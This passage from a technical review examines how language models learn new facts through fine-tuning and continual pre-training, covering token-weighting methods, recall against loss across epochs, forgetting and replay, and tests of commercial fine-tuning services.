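| Equal | 11.5% | 16 | 81.7% |
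| Learned (Train-Attention) | 42.9% | 4 | 89.8% |
| Answer token only (oracle) | 54.7% | 17 | 90.0% |

All the models had the same text and the same number of passes available, and only the token weights differed. Unequal weights nearly quintupled recall, as expected from the dilution argument. They also reduced forgetting, which fits the idea that training on filler causes side effects.

However, dilution cannot explain every failure. With the oracle, the entire training signal comes from the answer, so there is no dilution, yet the model still failed to recall 45% of the facts. It may have learned to produce "castle" in the original passage without being able to produce it in the new sentence, a problem that researchers have studied separately.

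The test may also account for part of the gain. After ordinary training on Wikipedia, a model could reasonably continue "Lochinvar is a" with "ruined" or "medieval", but the test's answer is "castle". A model trained only on answer tokens has practised producing the kind of word the test requires. Train-Attention has a similar advantage, because its weighting model learned from 4,166 other passages paired with facts in the form of a subject, a relation and an answer.

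Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are specific to the tasks used in training. On a different benchmark, the weights beat the older methods but did worse than weights learned for that benchmark.

### Choosing tokens without questions

Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, found a way to choose tokens without any sample questions. They first tracked the loss on individual tokens as a 1.1-billion-parameter model continued its pre-training on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. The loss fell noticeably on only 26% of tokens. It was low from the start on 51%, stayed high on 11%, and rose on 12%. A lot of training therefore goes into tokens on which the model makes no progress.

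Their method trains a reference model on a small, high-quality collection, then compares the two models' losses on every token:

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model

Only the tokens with the highest excess loss count in training, the top 60% for the smaller model and the top 70% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Suppose the model in training has a loss of 5.0 on "Reports" and the reference model has a loss of 4.9. The excess is only 0.1, because the word is hard for both, so training skips it. A step in a calculation with losses of 2.0 and 0.5 has an excess of 1.5, so training keeps it.

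On nine tests, mostly of mathematics, the smaller model averaged 21.6% after ordinary CPT and 38.1% with selected tokens. The larger one averaged 55.8% and 66.2%. But most of these tests measure reasoning, and the gains were smallest, at 1.7 and 2.0 points, on the science and mathematics questions from MMLU, probably the closest of the nine to a test of factual knowledge. The gains may also not come from token selection alone, because the reference model was trained on 500 million tokens of curated and AI-written mathematics that weren't in the ordinary CPT models' training data. After both kinds of model were fine-tuned on the same 69,000 worked solutions, the lead shrank to 6.2 and 2.7 points on a slightly different set of tests.

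A more basic problem for knowledge injection is that RHO-1 can find new facts only if the reference model has already learned them or can predict them better for some other reason. If the reference model was not trained on any text about belvarone, its loss on "10" is about the same as that of the model in training. The excess loss is then close to zero, so training skips the token that matters.

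In Seo and colleagues' experiment, a model trained with RHO-1 recalled 14.1% of the new facts, barely more than one trained with all tokens weighted equally. This was a weak test of RHO-1 because the reference model had the same weights as the learning model did at the start of training, so every token's excess loss was zero at that point.

Token weights can also be computed from word counts, without questions or a reference model. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (Li, Larson and Leach, September 2026) uses TF-IDF weights, which Hu and colleagues had used as a baseline, to try to stop models from reciting training text. Li and colleagues inserted 100 passages ten times each into a larger training collection, then prompted the trained model with the beginning of each passage. TF-IDF weights shortened the longest exact match between the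 output and the passage by an average of 14% across five models trained with LoRA, and by 58%, from 8.3 tokens to 3.5, in a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained with full fine-tuning.

Less recitation helps with privacy and copyright, but it could make models worse at learning facts. The model trained with equal weights reproduced word for word a passage about an artillery company moving to Little Rock in November 1860. The one trained with TF-IDF weights wrote instead about the arsenal closing in 1917, so it left out the passage's facts as well as its wording. This is a single example, and Li, Larson and Leach didn't test whether models learned new facts. They did test reading comprehension with the passage in the prompt, and exact-match accuracy fell by 0.3 to 1.4 points.

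TF-IDF could also miss the important token. In a collection of drug labels, the dose "10" is common, while the drug name "belvarone" is rare and appears three times on its own label. TF-IDF would therefore give the name a much larger weight than the dose.

### Weighting the tokens of an answer

Dilution can also happen in SFT, which normally gives every token of the response the same weight. A response as short as "10 mg" has nothing to dilute, but when the response includes several paragraphs of reasoning, the final answer may be a tiny part of the training signal.

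Pang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Token Cleaning*, make this argument about common phrases in answers, which they say can overshadow the words specific to a task. They drop the tokens on which a better model has the least advantage over the original one, much as RHO-1 does. Their theory gives an upper limit on the error from training on all the tokens:

error ≤ η + √(2 log(4/δ) / M)

Here η is the share of tokens with wrong labels, mostly tokens that training counts although they are not worth learning. M is the number of tokens, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Dropping tokens can lower η but also lowers M. At 95% confidence, the second term is about 0.030 for 10,000 tokens and 0.038 for 6,000. By this reasoning, dropping 40% of the tokens is worthwhile if it reduces the share of useless ones by more than a percentage point. However, the derivation assumes that tokens are independent,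 and words in a sentence depend on each other.

In *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025) took a more direct route. They ran ordinary SFT on reasoning followed by a final answer, then a second stage in which only the final answer counted toward the loss. A combined score for accuracy and correct formatting rose for all five models they tried, for example from 0.759 to 0.805 for Qwen2.5-7B, though some of the gain could come from the extra training. When they trained on the final answers alone from the start, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.502, largely because it stopped producing the required format, which shows that tokens that carry no facts can still teach a model how to present an answer.

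Many recent methods favour tokens the model already finds likely, which is almost the opposite of what the dilution argument supports. *PriFT* (2026) lists DFT, TALR and ProFit as examples. DFT multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, p. The gradient on the correct token's score then has size p(1 − p) instead of 1 − p, so very unlikely tokens have almost no effect.

*Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu et al., 2025) shows when this helps. On mathematics, where models already gave the training text an average probability of about 0.8, the change raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score from 22.7% to 36.5%. On medical reasoning, where the average probability was about 0.5, it made no clear difference. On text-art puzzles, where the models started with almost no relevant knowledge, the standard loss did better.

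Facts that are new to a model resemble the puzzles more than the mathematics. In the invented 100-token passage, DFT would raise the facts' share of the gradient from 11% under the standard loss to 19%, because the model already gives them a moderate probability. If they started with a probability of 0.01, DFT would instead reduce their share from 15% to 1%. DFT therefore suits a fact like "Rishi" but is a bad choice for a drug that was absent from the model's training data.

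Li, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that a token's low probability doesn't by itself show whether the token is worth learning. It might be valuable new information, an error or an arbitrary choice of words. Some methods also use entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. EAFT gives little weight to a token when the model confidently predicts a different one, because the training text may be wrong. This would be unhelpful when a fact has changed. If a drug's dose falls from 40 mg to 10 mg and the model is confident about "40", EAFT would reduce the weight of "10".

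### Slow learning or failed use?

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *VCORE* that weighting all tokens equally gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the language-modelling loss, meaning that the estimate equals the true gradient when averaged over many random batches. Equal weights are therefore the right choice if the goal is to predict text like the training text. Someone who wants a model to answer questions may reasonably choose different weights, but should expect some loss elsewhere, as Shi and colleagues saw with formatting.

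Gong and colleagues reweight tokens anyway, according to how much each is likely to reduce the overall loss. Their method averaged 31.0% across four models and tests of mathematics, code and general reasoning, against 29.0% for ordinary SFT and 30.0% for DFT. Strongly unequal weights caused sudden jumps in the loss until the researchers added a correction for the size of each update. A baseline that ignored a random 80% of the reasoning tokens averaged 28.8%, almost the same as training on all of them. Most tokens in reasoning text seem to be redundant, and it hardly matters which ones are used for training.

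A more serious objection is that dilution should wear off with repetition. As a model trains repeatedly on the same passage, even "Reports" becomes predictable in that place, and its gradient shrinks. Suppose that in the invented passage the filler has reached a probability of 0.90 and the easy tokens 0.99, while the facts are still at 0.30. The facts would then supply 52% of the total without any reweighting. A model that trains on a small collection for long enough should eventually fit the fact tokens too. Dilution would then explain why a model learns slowly from one pass, which is what Hu and colleagues tested, but not why it still can't answer questions after many passes.

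Seo and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because 30 passes with equal weights never raised recall above 11.5%. The model may still not have learned the answer tokens, which would support dilution, or it may have learned them in their original passages but been unable to produce them in a new sentence. Measuring the probability that the model gave "castle" in the original passage would distinguish these explanations. Average loss is not a reliable substitute, because *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that it can fall without a matching gain in knowledge. The oracle's 45% failure rate suggests that the second explanation accounts for at least some of the failures.

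*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) draws a similar distinction from earlier research: unfamiliar facts take longer to learn, and once learned they are easier to recite than to combine with other knowledge. Dilution is a plausible cause of the slow learning, but a much less plausible cause of the difficulty in combining facts, because by then the model has already learned the tokens. The CaMeLS and Train-Attention experiments can't settle that point because they tested only recall.

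## Continual pre-training on revised Wikipedia pages

If dilution only slows learning, a model that trains repeatedly on the same pages should get steadily better at answering questions about them. A single test at the end of training can't show whether this happens, so *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, January 2026) tested three models after every epoch, or complete pass over the training text. The loss fell throughout, but recall often rose briefly and then dropped again.

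### Pages the model already knew

Mousavi and colleagues chose conditions that should suit CPT. One of their models, OLMo-7B, has public training data, so they could replace Wikipedia pages from that data with the latest versions. The model had already been trained on pages with the same style, layout and much of the same content, so only the updates were new, which makes this an easier test than a folder of drug labels would be.

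The pages concern 100 entities: 50 people and 50 places. Half of each group appear very often in OLMo's training data and half less often. The researchers collected each entity's own page and the 99 other pages that mention it most, for a total of 9,171 unique pages. The other two models were LLaMA-3.1-8B and LLaMA-3.2-1B, whose training data is not public but very likely includes Wikipedia.

GPT-4o drafted questions from each entity's page, and the researchers kept ten per entity. Some are about the present, such as a politician's current office, and others are about fixed facts, a particular period or a link to another entity. Some reword another question. The score is the share of words in the correct answer that appear in the model's answer, so "King Charles" scores 50% if the correct answer is "Charles III".

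An entity counts as known when its average score over the ten questions is at least 60%. Comparing each epoch with the one before gives three outcomes:

- Acquisition: below 60% before, at least 60% now
- Retention: at least 60% both times
- Forgetting: at least 60% before, below 60% now

These labels can make learning look more erratic than it is. An entity counts as forgotten if the model goes from six correct answers about it to five, but doesn't count as acquired if the model goes from one to five. The questions also cover whole pages, not just the updates, so a rise in recall could partly come from old facts that became easier to retrieve.

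### Lower loss without better recall

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. With ordinary CPT using LoRA, perplexity and average recall changed as follows:

| Model | Measure | Before | Epoch 2 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 6 | Epoch 8 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
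| OLMo-7B | Perplexity | – | 8.28 | 8.05 | 7.89 | 7.76 | 7.65 |
| | Recall (%) | 41 | 45 | 41 | 39 | 38 | 35 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Perplexity | – | 7.16 | 6.54 | 6.12 | 5.80 | 5.56 |
| | Recall (%) | 52 | 52 | 48 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Perplexity | – | 11.66 | 11.06 | 10.73 | 10.49 | 10.30 |
| | Recall (%) | 30 | 35 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

In OLMo, the clearest case, recall rose by four points and then fell to six points below its starting level, while perplexity kept improving. With an added penalty on changing too fast, OLMo's recall peaked at 49% at epoch 2 but fell to 42% by epoch 10. LLaMA-3.1-8B learned nothing measurable in ten epochs. LLaMA-3.2-1B doesn't fit the pattern, because it gained ten points by epoch 4 and kept them.

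Mousavi and colleagues conclude that developers should decide when to stop training by testing recall, since the loss doesn't show when facts are gained or lost. This is sensible, because the OLMo checkpoint with the lowest loss in the table had the worst recall. But the loss fell very little. A model that had memorized the pages would have a perplexity close to 1, so after ten passes OLMo probably still couldn't complete many of their sentences. The researchers also picked the learning rates that gave the lowest perplexity, a measure they found unreliable, and rates chosen for recall might have worked better.

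Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) found earlier signs of the same problem in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*. They trained three 7-billion-parameter models for up to five passes over Wikipedia text about US events from August to November 2023. The training loss dropped sharply after each pass, a sign that the models were memorising the text. On 910 four-option questions, however, Mistral-7B improved only from 48.1% to 50.4%, and Llama2-7B fell from 35.3% to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. With RAG and no further training, the two models scored 87.5% and 58.5%. This comparison favoured RAG, because GPT-4 had written each question from a single passage that the search could find. Still, Ovadia and colleagues reasonably concluded that a model can memorise a sentence without knowing what it says.

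*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) likewise found no clear relationship between perplexity and domain knowledge as Llama2-7B was trained on a series of scientific fields. Perplexity measured before training can still help select data. *Perplexity-Aware Data Scaling Law* (2025) used a model's initial perplexity on medical text to find gaps in its knowledge, and got better results from the selected documents than from ordinary CPT on much more data.

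### Common and rare entities

Mousavi and colleagues report that the strongest predictor of whether a model learned the updates about an entity was how often that entity appeared in the original training data. By the 60% standard, the models barely learned anything about the rarer entities. Even these entities, which include Rafael Nadal, Michelle Obama and Babylon, each appear in at least 1,000 documents, whereas a newly approved drug would appear in none.

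The average scores give a more complicated picture. The table below compares the best CPT checkpoint for each model with RAG, either searching all the pages or receiving the right one:

| Model | Entities | Before (%) | Best CPT (%) | RAG, all pages (%) | RAG, right page (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Common | 49 | 56 | 56 | 64 |
| | Rare | 33 | 42 | 47 | 61 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Common | 60 | 63 | 63 | 67 |
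| | Rare | 44 | 47 | 55 | 70 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | Common | 38 | 50 | 56 | 62 |
| | Rare | 22 | 33 | 44 | 58 |

CPT added about as many points for rare entities as for common ones, but rare entities started lower, so more of them remained under 60%. Putting the right page in the prompt improved scores more for rare entities than for common ones. CPT therefore achieved a smaller share of that improvement for rare entities, 12–32% compared with 43–50%. LLaMA-3.1-8B had the worst result, scoring 47% on rare entities after CPT and 70% with the right page in its prompt.

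These figures overstate how well CPT works, because the researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same questions. But no model scored above 70% even when given the right page, so some of the low scores after CPT must come from trouble understanding the question or matching the expected wording rather than from a failure to learn.

### A hundred passes

Mousavi and colleagues also trained LLaMA-3.2-1B for 100 epochs on only the 100 entities' own pages. Its recall peaked at 37–38% between epochs 3 and 5, then fell to 20–23%, below the 30% it had before training. Perplexity fell quickly and levelled off.

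Dilution should matter less with this much repetition, so slow learning can't explain the collapse. Training on unimportant words might explain it, if the adjustments that fit those words eventually damage both the model's knowledge of the new facts and its ability to answer questions. Repeating the run with more weight on the fact tokens in the loss would test this.

The collapse may also have occurred mostly because the model became bad at answering questions of any kind, rather than because it lost the facts. Its average on two tests of unrelated skills fell from 50% to below 30% within ten epochs. Having it complete sentences from the pages would have shown whether it still retained the facts.

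### Changes inside the model

To explain the unstable recall, Mousavi and colleagues studied which parts of LLaMA-3.2-1B are used to recall a fact. They treated the model as a network of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Each edge in the network carries one part's output to another.

They gave the model a prompt such as "The name of the current head of state of France is", then replaced the country with another one. This let them estimate how much each edge contributed to the model's preference for the right name. The 50,000 edges with the largest contributions formed the "knowledge circuit". After each epoch, they found the circuit again and measured its overlap with the original one:

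overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit

The overlap dropped sharply after the first epoch and kept declining. This measure falls quickly as edges change. If half of the 50,000 edges stay the same, the overlap is 25,000 / 75,000, or 33%.

Mousavi and colleagues take this as evidence that CPT keeps changing the pathways used to recall a fact instead of strengthening them, and that this causes forgetting. But the same model's recall stayed at 40% from epoch 4 to epoch 10, so its circuits could change a great deal without lowering average recall. Many of the 50,000 edges may also matter very little, in which case small changes could move them into or out of the circuit.

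The test covers only 16 countries and one kind of fact. Its correct answers include Karol Nawrocki and Catherine Connolly, who became presidents of Poland and Ireland in the second half of 2025. But the stated download date for the training pages is 2 January 2025. Unless that date is a misprint, the pages couldn't have taught the model that either of them was president.

### Learning or stability

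Mousavi and colleagues tried four additions to plain LoRA training. One puts tags around the names of people, places and organisations to help the model connect different mentions of the same entity. Another is a curriculum that leaves out an entity's pages while the model scores at least 60% on that entity and brings them back if the score falls below that.

The other two add a penalty to the loss when the model's predictions move away from those of a reference model:

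L = L_CPT + λ KL(M_ref ‖ M_t)

KL divergence measures how much the two sets of predictions differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reference is either the original model, with λ = 10, or the model from the previous epoch, with λ = 1. These are the results for OLMo, where "other skills" is the average score on MMLU and on SocialIQA, a test about everyday social situations:

| Training | Recall, epoch 2 (%) | Other skills, epoch 2 (%) | Recall, epoch 10 (%) | Other skills, epoch 10 (%) |
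|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 64 | 41 | 64 |
| LoRA alone | 45 | 54 | 35 | 56 |
| Entity tags | 42 | 53 | 37 | 55 |
| Curriculum | 43 | 57 | 36 | 55 |
| Penalty, previous epoch | 49 | 60 | 42 | 56 |
| Penalty, original model | 41 | 63 | 43 | 62 |

Keeping the model close to its original predictions protected its other skills, but the model learned almost nothing. The penalty based on the previous epoch gave the best recall, at least for a few epochs. Tags and the curriculum didn't help. Tags lowered perplexity to 4.74 at epoch 2, but probably because they are easy to predict, which is another reason not to judge learning by the loss.

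Every model got worse at other skills from the first epoch unless the penalty kept it close to the original. With plain LoRA, LLaMA-3.1-8B dropped from 72% to 54% by epoch 2 and to 44% by epoch 10. Part of the drop is probably because the models stopped answering in the required format. All three were instruction-tuned models that then trained on plain text, and the test required them to reply with a letter. LLaMA-3.2-1B ended at 27% on SocialIQA, below the roughly 33% expected from picking one of the three options at random.

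CPT doesn't always do this much damage. When Öncel and colleagues trained models on recent web pages, every model's average over 13 general tests stayed within one percentage point of where it started. The training data ran to billions of tokens and included many older pages, and the researchers reported the best of several learning rates. Across 191 measurements, the models still lost roughly 0.6 correct answers for each new one they gained, though guessing accounts for some of this.

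The training method may explain part of the difference. Mousavi and colleagues used LoRA in all their runs and applied it to only two of the matrices in each attention layer. The feed-forward layers, which researchers generally think store much of a model's factual knowledge, stayed frozen. When Öncel and colleagues applied LoRA to both kinds of layer in Llama-3.2-3B, it nearly matched full training. The F1 score on new events rose from 0.484 to 0.534 with LoRA at rank 256 and to 0.540 with full training. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found that full fine-tuning at a suitably low learning rate could teach a model more than LoRA while causing less forgetting.

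Mousavi and colleagues also trained on the same pages repeatedly without rewording them. Ovadia and colleagues had already found that paraphrases raised accuracy, so the results show the limits of continual pre-training on repeated text, not of continual pre-training in general.

### Why old facts need replay

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, developed a theory of why CPT erases old facts. They analyse a transformer with a single layer that learns facts made up of a subject, a relation and an answer. In simplified form, its score for an answer o is

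score(o) = Σ z(s) y(o, s), summed over the tokens s in the prompt

Here y(o, s) is how strongly token s supports answer o, and z(s) is how much the model attends to s. Training moves y towards values that depend on how often s and o occur together in the current training text. Suppose the original text pairs "gout" with the drug allopurinol, and the new text pairs it only with belvarone. With enough training, "gout" will support belvarone and no longer support allopurinol, regardless of what the model had learned before.

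A common defence against forgetting is to penalise changes to important weights:

L = L_new + (k/2) Σ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ* is a weight's value before CPT, ωᵢ is its importance and k is the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues argue that this slows forgetting without changing where training ends up. That isn't true of such penalties in general, since a strong enough penalty on every weight would stop the model from changing at all. The argument depends on some of the weights that hold a fact having almost no measured importance, so that they remain free to move.

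Replay, which mixes old text into the new, does change the end point. If a share α of the text is new, y moves towards a mixture of the two sets of associations:

target = (1 − α) × old associations + α × new associations

Wang and colleagues tested both methods by training on invented biographies of 100,000 people, then using CPT on biographies of 20,000 others. Pythia-160M's accuracy on the first token of answers about the original people fell from 95% to 9%. The weight penalty left it at 9% at all three strengths tested and made the model much worse at giving complete answers about the new people.

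With replay, a different model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, kept 94% accuracy on the original people when 10% of the training text was old biographies, one for each person. Without replay, accuracy was 25%. When the replayed text had two biographies each for half of the original people, accuracy was 83%. Even if the model got everyone in that half right, it must have scored at least 66% on the other half, so replay also protected facts that were not replayed.

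These models are small and the facts are very regular, and the theory doesn't explain all of OLMo's results. The one-layer model doesn't forget a fact as long as training on it continues, but OLMo's recall fell while it was still training on the same pages.

Which old text to replay also matters. Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, trained models on updates to Wikipedia and scheduled replay the way flashcard programs schedule reviews. Text the model predicts badly comes back at the next step, and text it predicts well comes back after longer and longer gaps. In TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on old facts fell from 54.3% to 11.7% without replay. It fell to 25.2% when randomly chosen old text made up about 20% of training, and to 49.0% with the schedule.

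The questions were multiple-choice, in the style of MMLU, so 11.7% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model had probably forgotten the answer format as well as the facts. The effect was much smaller in Llama-3.2-3B, where accuracy fell from 50.2% to 43.0% without replay and was 51.6% with the schedule.

### A separate module for new knowledge

Another way to protect old knowledge is to store new knowledge in different weights. *RING* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) copies a model's feed-forward layers to create a "knowledge expert" and keeps the originals unchanged. A router chooses between the two for each token. CPT updates only part of the knowledge expert. SFT and then reinforcement learning on questions train the model to write out a relevant passage from memory before answering.

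Xu and colleagues tested this on about 170,000 news articles published after the models' original training. These are the scores in English:

| Method | Qwen3-8B (%) | Qwen3-14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No new training | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| LoRA | 21.4 | 22.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.9 | 28.8 |
| RING | 35.1 | 41.2 |
| RAG, one passage | 33.8 | 31.8 |
| RAG, best version | 39.5 | 38.3 |

RING beat the other training methods and, in the larger model, the best version of RAG. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it also started answering about ten times faster than that version. But updating its knowledge requires more training, and a passage the model writes from memory may contain errors that a stored document wouldn't.

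Using a separate expert seems to reduce forgetting. When the researchers added articles in stages, from 20,000 to 100,000, accuracy with full fine-tuning fell from about 27% to 12%, while RING stayed above 30%. The separate expert contributed less to RING's accuracy when it learned the articles all at once. A version without the expert scored 30.6%, against 35.1% for the complete system.

Training the model to search its own memory made a bigger difference. RING scored 28.4% after SFT alone and 35.1% after reinforcement learning, although the design keeps the stored knowledge fixed during both stages. Even on articles the model had memorised well, as measured by low perplexity, accuracy rose from about 20% to more than 32%. So at least some of the answers the model missed after CPT and SFT were already in its weights, and it needed practice at retrieving them.

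## Question-answer pairs as training text: what they teach and what they damage

RING was first trained on the articles through CPT, then on questions. A simpler option is to skip the articles and train on questions and answers alone. *From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) studied when this works, starting with two experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that had nearly opposite results.

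In the first experiment, they rewrote 1,500 short chats in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic, and trained a separate copy of the model on each tone. Another model then matched ten replies to the ten tones with 96.3% accuracy, compared with about 10% for guessing. In the second, they trained Gemini on the full text of 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, after its knowledge cutoff. They asked it questions such as what heat index the town of Iba in the Philippines recorded on 28 April 2024, and it answered 11% of the questions correctly. Both experiments used LoRA and 40 passes over the training text.

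These experiments differ in almost every respect, so comparing them gives only weak evidence for the usual conclusion that fine-tuning teaches style well and facts badly. A tone is a single thing to learn, while the articles contain hundreds of facts, many of them numbers. The tone models were also trained and tested on chats, while the other model was trained on articles and tested with an exam.

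### Changing one thing at a time

To find out which differences matter, Zhao and colleagues varied five of them:

| What varied | Options |
|---|---|
| Number of facts | 20, 200 or 4,000 |
| Type of fact | Number, category or emotion |
| Subject | Real entity, fictional entity, or a persona for the model to adopt |
| Training text | Question-answer pairs, pairs within longer conversations, pairs answered in character, articles, or worked reasoning |
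| Test | Direct, conversational or in-character questions, filling a gap in an article, finishing a sentence in an article, or reasoning |

The researchers trained nearly 700 models and ran six tests on each, which they describe as nearly 4,000 fine-tuning experiments. The facts were invented, for example that a fictional Swiss referee showed 317 yellow cards in his career. Each dataset had about 10,000 characters of text per fact, whatever form the text took. The researchers kept only test questions that the model got right five times out of five with the relevant information in its prompt. Low scores therefore can't be blamed on questions that were too hard, as they could be in several of the experiments described earlier.

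Zhao and colleagues found that when models had 20 facts to learn, question-answer pairs gave the best or nearly the best accuracy on every test except reasoning. Articles were among the worst training texts. Models do better when the test resembles their training text, but this explains only part of the difference, because models trained on question-answer pairs were better at filling gaps in articles than models trained on articles.

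Dilution could explain this. A typical answer in the training data is that a certain writer has cited 10 different authors as influences, so the fact makes up a good share of the tokens that count toward the loss. A typical article about a shrub includes the number of valleys where it grows (142), its stem length, its yearly number of seeds, the soil it prefers and about a dozen other figures. The article has little filler, but any one fact is still a small part of it.

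The other explanation is that the two formats teach the model to produce the fact from different cues. In a question-answer pair, the number comes straight after a question that names the subject, as it does in the test. In the article, "142" comes after a long run of other details, which the model can learn to rely on. Zhao and colleagues lean towards this explanation, citing earlier evidence that models struggle to recall facts from the middle of a long document. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because rewriting an article as questions changes both the share of fact tokens and the words that come before them. Giving "142" more weight in an otherwise unchanged article would help separate them.

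The comparison is also between two SFT formats rather than between SFT and CPT, because the articles in the training examples are replies to requests such as "Tell me about encountering *Ephedra khinganica* in its natural habitat." The article format is, however, much closer to the text used in CPT.

### Numbers, personas and larger sets of facts

Numbers were harder to learn than categories from every kind of training text, especially from articles. The models usually got the order of magnitude right but not the exact number. For example, one model's answer was that 912 people had donated to a campaign, when the correct number was 578. Zhao and colleagues have no convincing explanation. This matters for drug labels, for example, because answering "40 mg" instead of "10 mg" gets the order of magnitude right but could harm the patient.

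Facts about a persona were not clearly easier to learn than facts about the outside world, which counts against the idea that models can learn style but not knowledge. Accuracy fell roughly as a power law as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the researchers increased the training text in proportion and trained for more passes.

The researchers limit their conclusions to datasets of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens and expect much larger ones, which are effectively CPT, to behave differently. Twenty facts at 10,000 characters each come to about 50,000 tokens, well within that range. At the same length per fact, 4,000 facts would need about 10 million tokens, so the result on larger sets of facts falls outside the range. Gemini 1.5 also dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current models. The smaller Flash version showed the same patterns as Pro, but this is little evidence that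 much stronger models would too.

### Reasoning with a new fact

Question-answer pairs lost their advantage on reasoning tests. Models trained on worked reasoning did better on those tests, though still poorly, and were worse at direct questions.

The reasoning examples show one reason the task is hard. In one, the question is how many members of parliament a High Commissioner to Australia might realistically aim to meet in four years. The worked answer uses the invented fact that a diplomat called Brenton Browder met 107 of them. The question doesn't mention Browder, so the model has to recall him without a cue, unless the fact is in its prompt. The low scores therefore show that models often fail to recall a new fact when it would help, which is a different problem from being unable to reason with it. The question about belvarone and clarithromycin would be easier in this respect because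 it names the drug.

### The same facts in four training tasks

Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, compared question answering with three other fine-tuning tasks. They collected 126 facts about events of 2024, such as the Olympics and the fall of the Assad regime, and wrote each one up in four ways:

- a question with its answer
- a sentence with its most important information left blank
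- a French sentence to translate into English
- a sentence to convert into JSON, a structured data format

They tested the models with reworded direct questions and with broader ones that required applying the fact. These are the averages for the five models in their main comparison:

| Training task | Direct questions (%) | Broader questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 53 | 24 |
| Filling blanks | 34 | 15 |
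| Converting to JSON | 20 | 16 |
| Translation | 16 | 12 |

Jan and colleagues report slightly different overall averages for direct questions: 48% for question answering, 32% for blanks, 20% for JSON and 17% for translation. Before training, most models scored 5–10%.

They conclude that models retain more when the task requires them to understand the content. A simpler explanation is that a French sentence about the Olympics already contains the fact, so the model can translate it into English without storing anything. The model gives the right tokens a high probability from the start, so training on them hardly changes the weights. A question doesn't contain its answer, so the model can lower its loss only by learning the answer. Filling in blanks also requires the model to supply missing information, but question answering has a further advantage because the test consists of questions.

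If this is right, whether the model memorises a fact depends on whether the prompt reveals it. That would help when designing training data, since a task can look demanding and still leave the model nothing to memorise.

Larger models retained more. After question-answer training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered 38% of direct questions correctly, and the 72-billion-parameter model answered 72%. Even the largest model did much worse on the broader questions. This may be partly because those questions are harder in themselves, so it helps to test models with the facts in the prompt, as Zhao and colleagues did.

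### Commercial fine-tuning services

Many developers can train a leading model only by uploading question-answer pairs to the company that owns it. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested OpenAI's and Google's fine-tuning services on five models. Of its four datasets, two contain new facts, one from September 2024 news and the other about invented people. The other two change existing facts, one with real updates to medical guidelines and the other with invented new names for functions in a programming library.

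These are the results for the three OpenAI models, using the best number of passes for each:

| Test | GPT-4o mini (%) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, trained question | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| News, reworded | 98 | 66 | 56 |
| People, trained question | 100 | 99 | 91 |
| People, reworded | 89 | 35 | 19 |
| People, comparing two, before training | 37 | 35 | 34 |
| People, comparing two, after training | 30 | 29 | 39 |
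| Guidelines, trained question | 96 | 60 | 72 |
| Guidelines, applied to a patient | 54 | 36 | 30 |
| New function name, trained question | 100 | 100 | 94 |
| New function name, used in code | 18 | 6 | 6 |

The models could recite nearly all the news and the facts about people, but that didn't help them compare two people. For example, a model that had learned two people's weights was no better at saying which one was heavier. If all these comparisons were yes-or-no questions, the scores were below the 50% expected from guessing. The models may often have failed to give a usable answer, so the scores are weak evidence of how well they could have compared the facts.

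A vaccination example shows more clearly that a model can recall a new fact but fail to apply it. After training, GPT-4o correctly answered that routine vaccination against RSV, a respiratory virus, now starts at 75 for adults without other conditions. But when asked about a healthy 72-year-old woman, it recommended the vaccine because she was over 60, the old threshold.

The models also learned to answer when they shouldn't. GPT-4o learned that the temperature at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on 8 September 2024 was 103 degrees. Asked about the same date in 2025, which was then still in the future, it gave the same answer. The OpenAI models correctly declined only 4–10% of questions like this.

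Wu and colleagues report that models averaged 37% on modified questions about new facts and 19% on those about updated facts. These averages include Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, which barely learned the training pairs themselves. Without these two models, the averages are about 60% and 25%. Zhao and colleagues had taught the same two models many facts with question-answer pairs, so the Google service or its default settings are a more likely cause of the failure than the models. Wu and colleagues also saw Gemini refuse to answer questions about the invented people even after training.

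Three other kinds of training text made from the news did no better than question-answer pairs: sentences with the answer masked, the bare fact as a reply, and the bare fact as a reply to an instruction to learn it.

### Sorting facts into known and unknown

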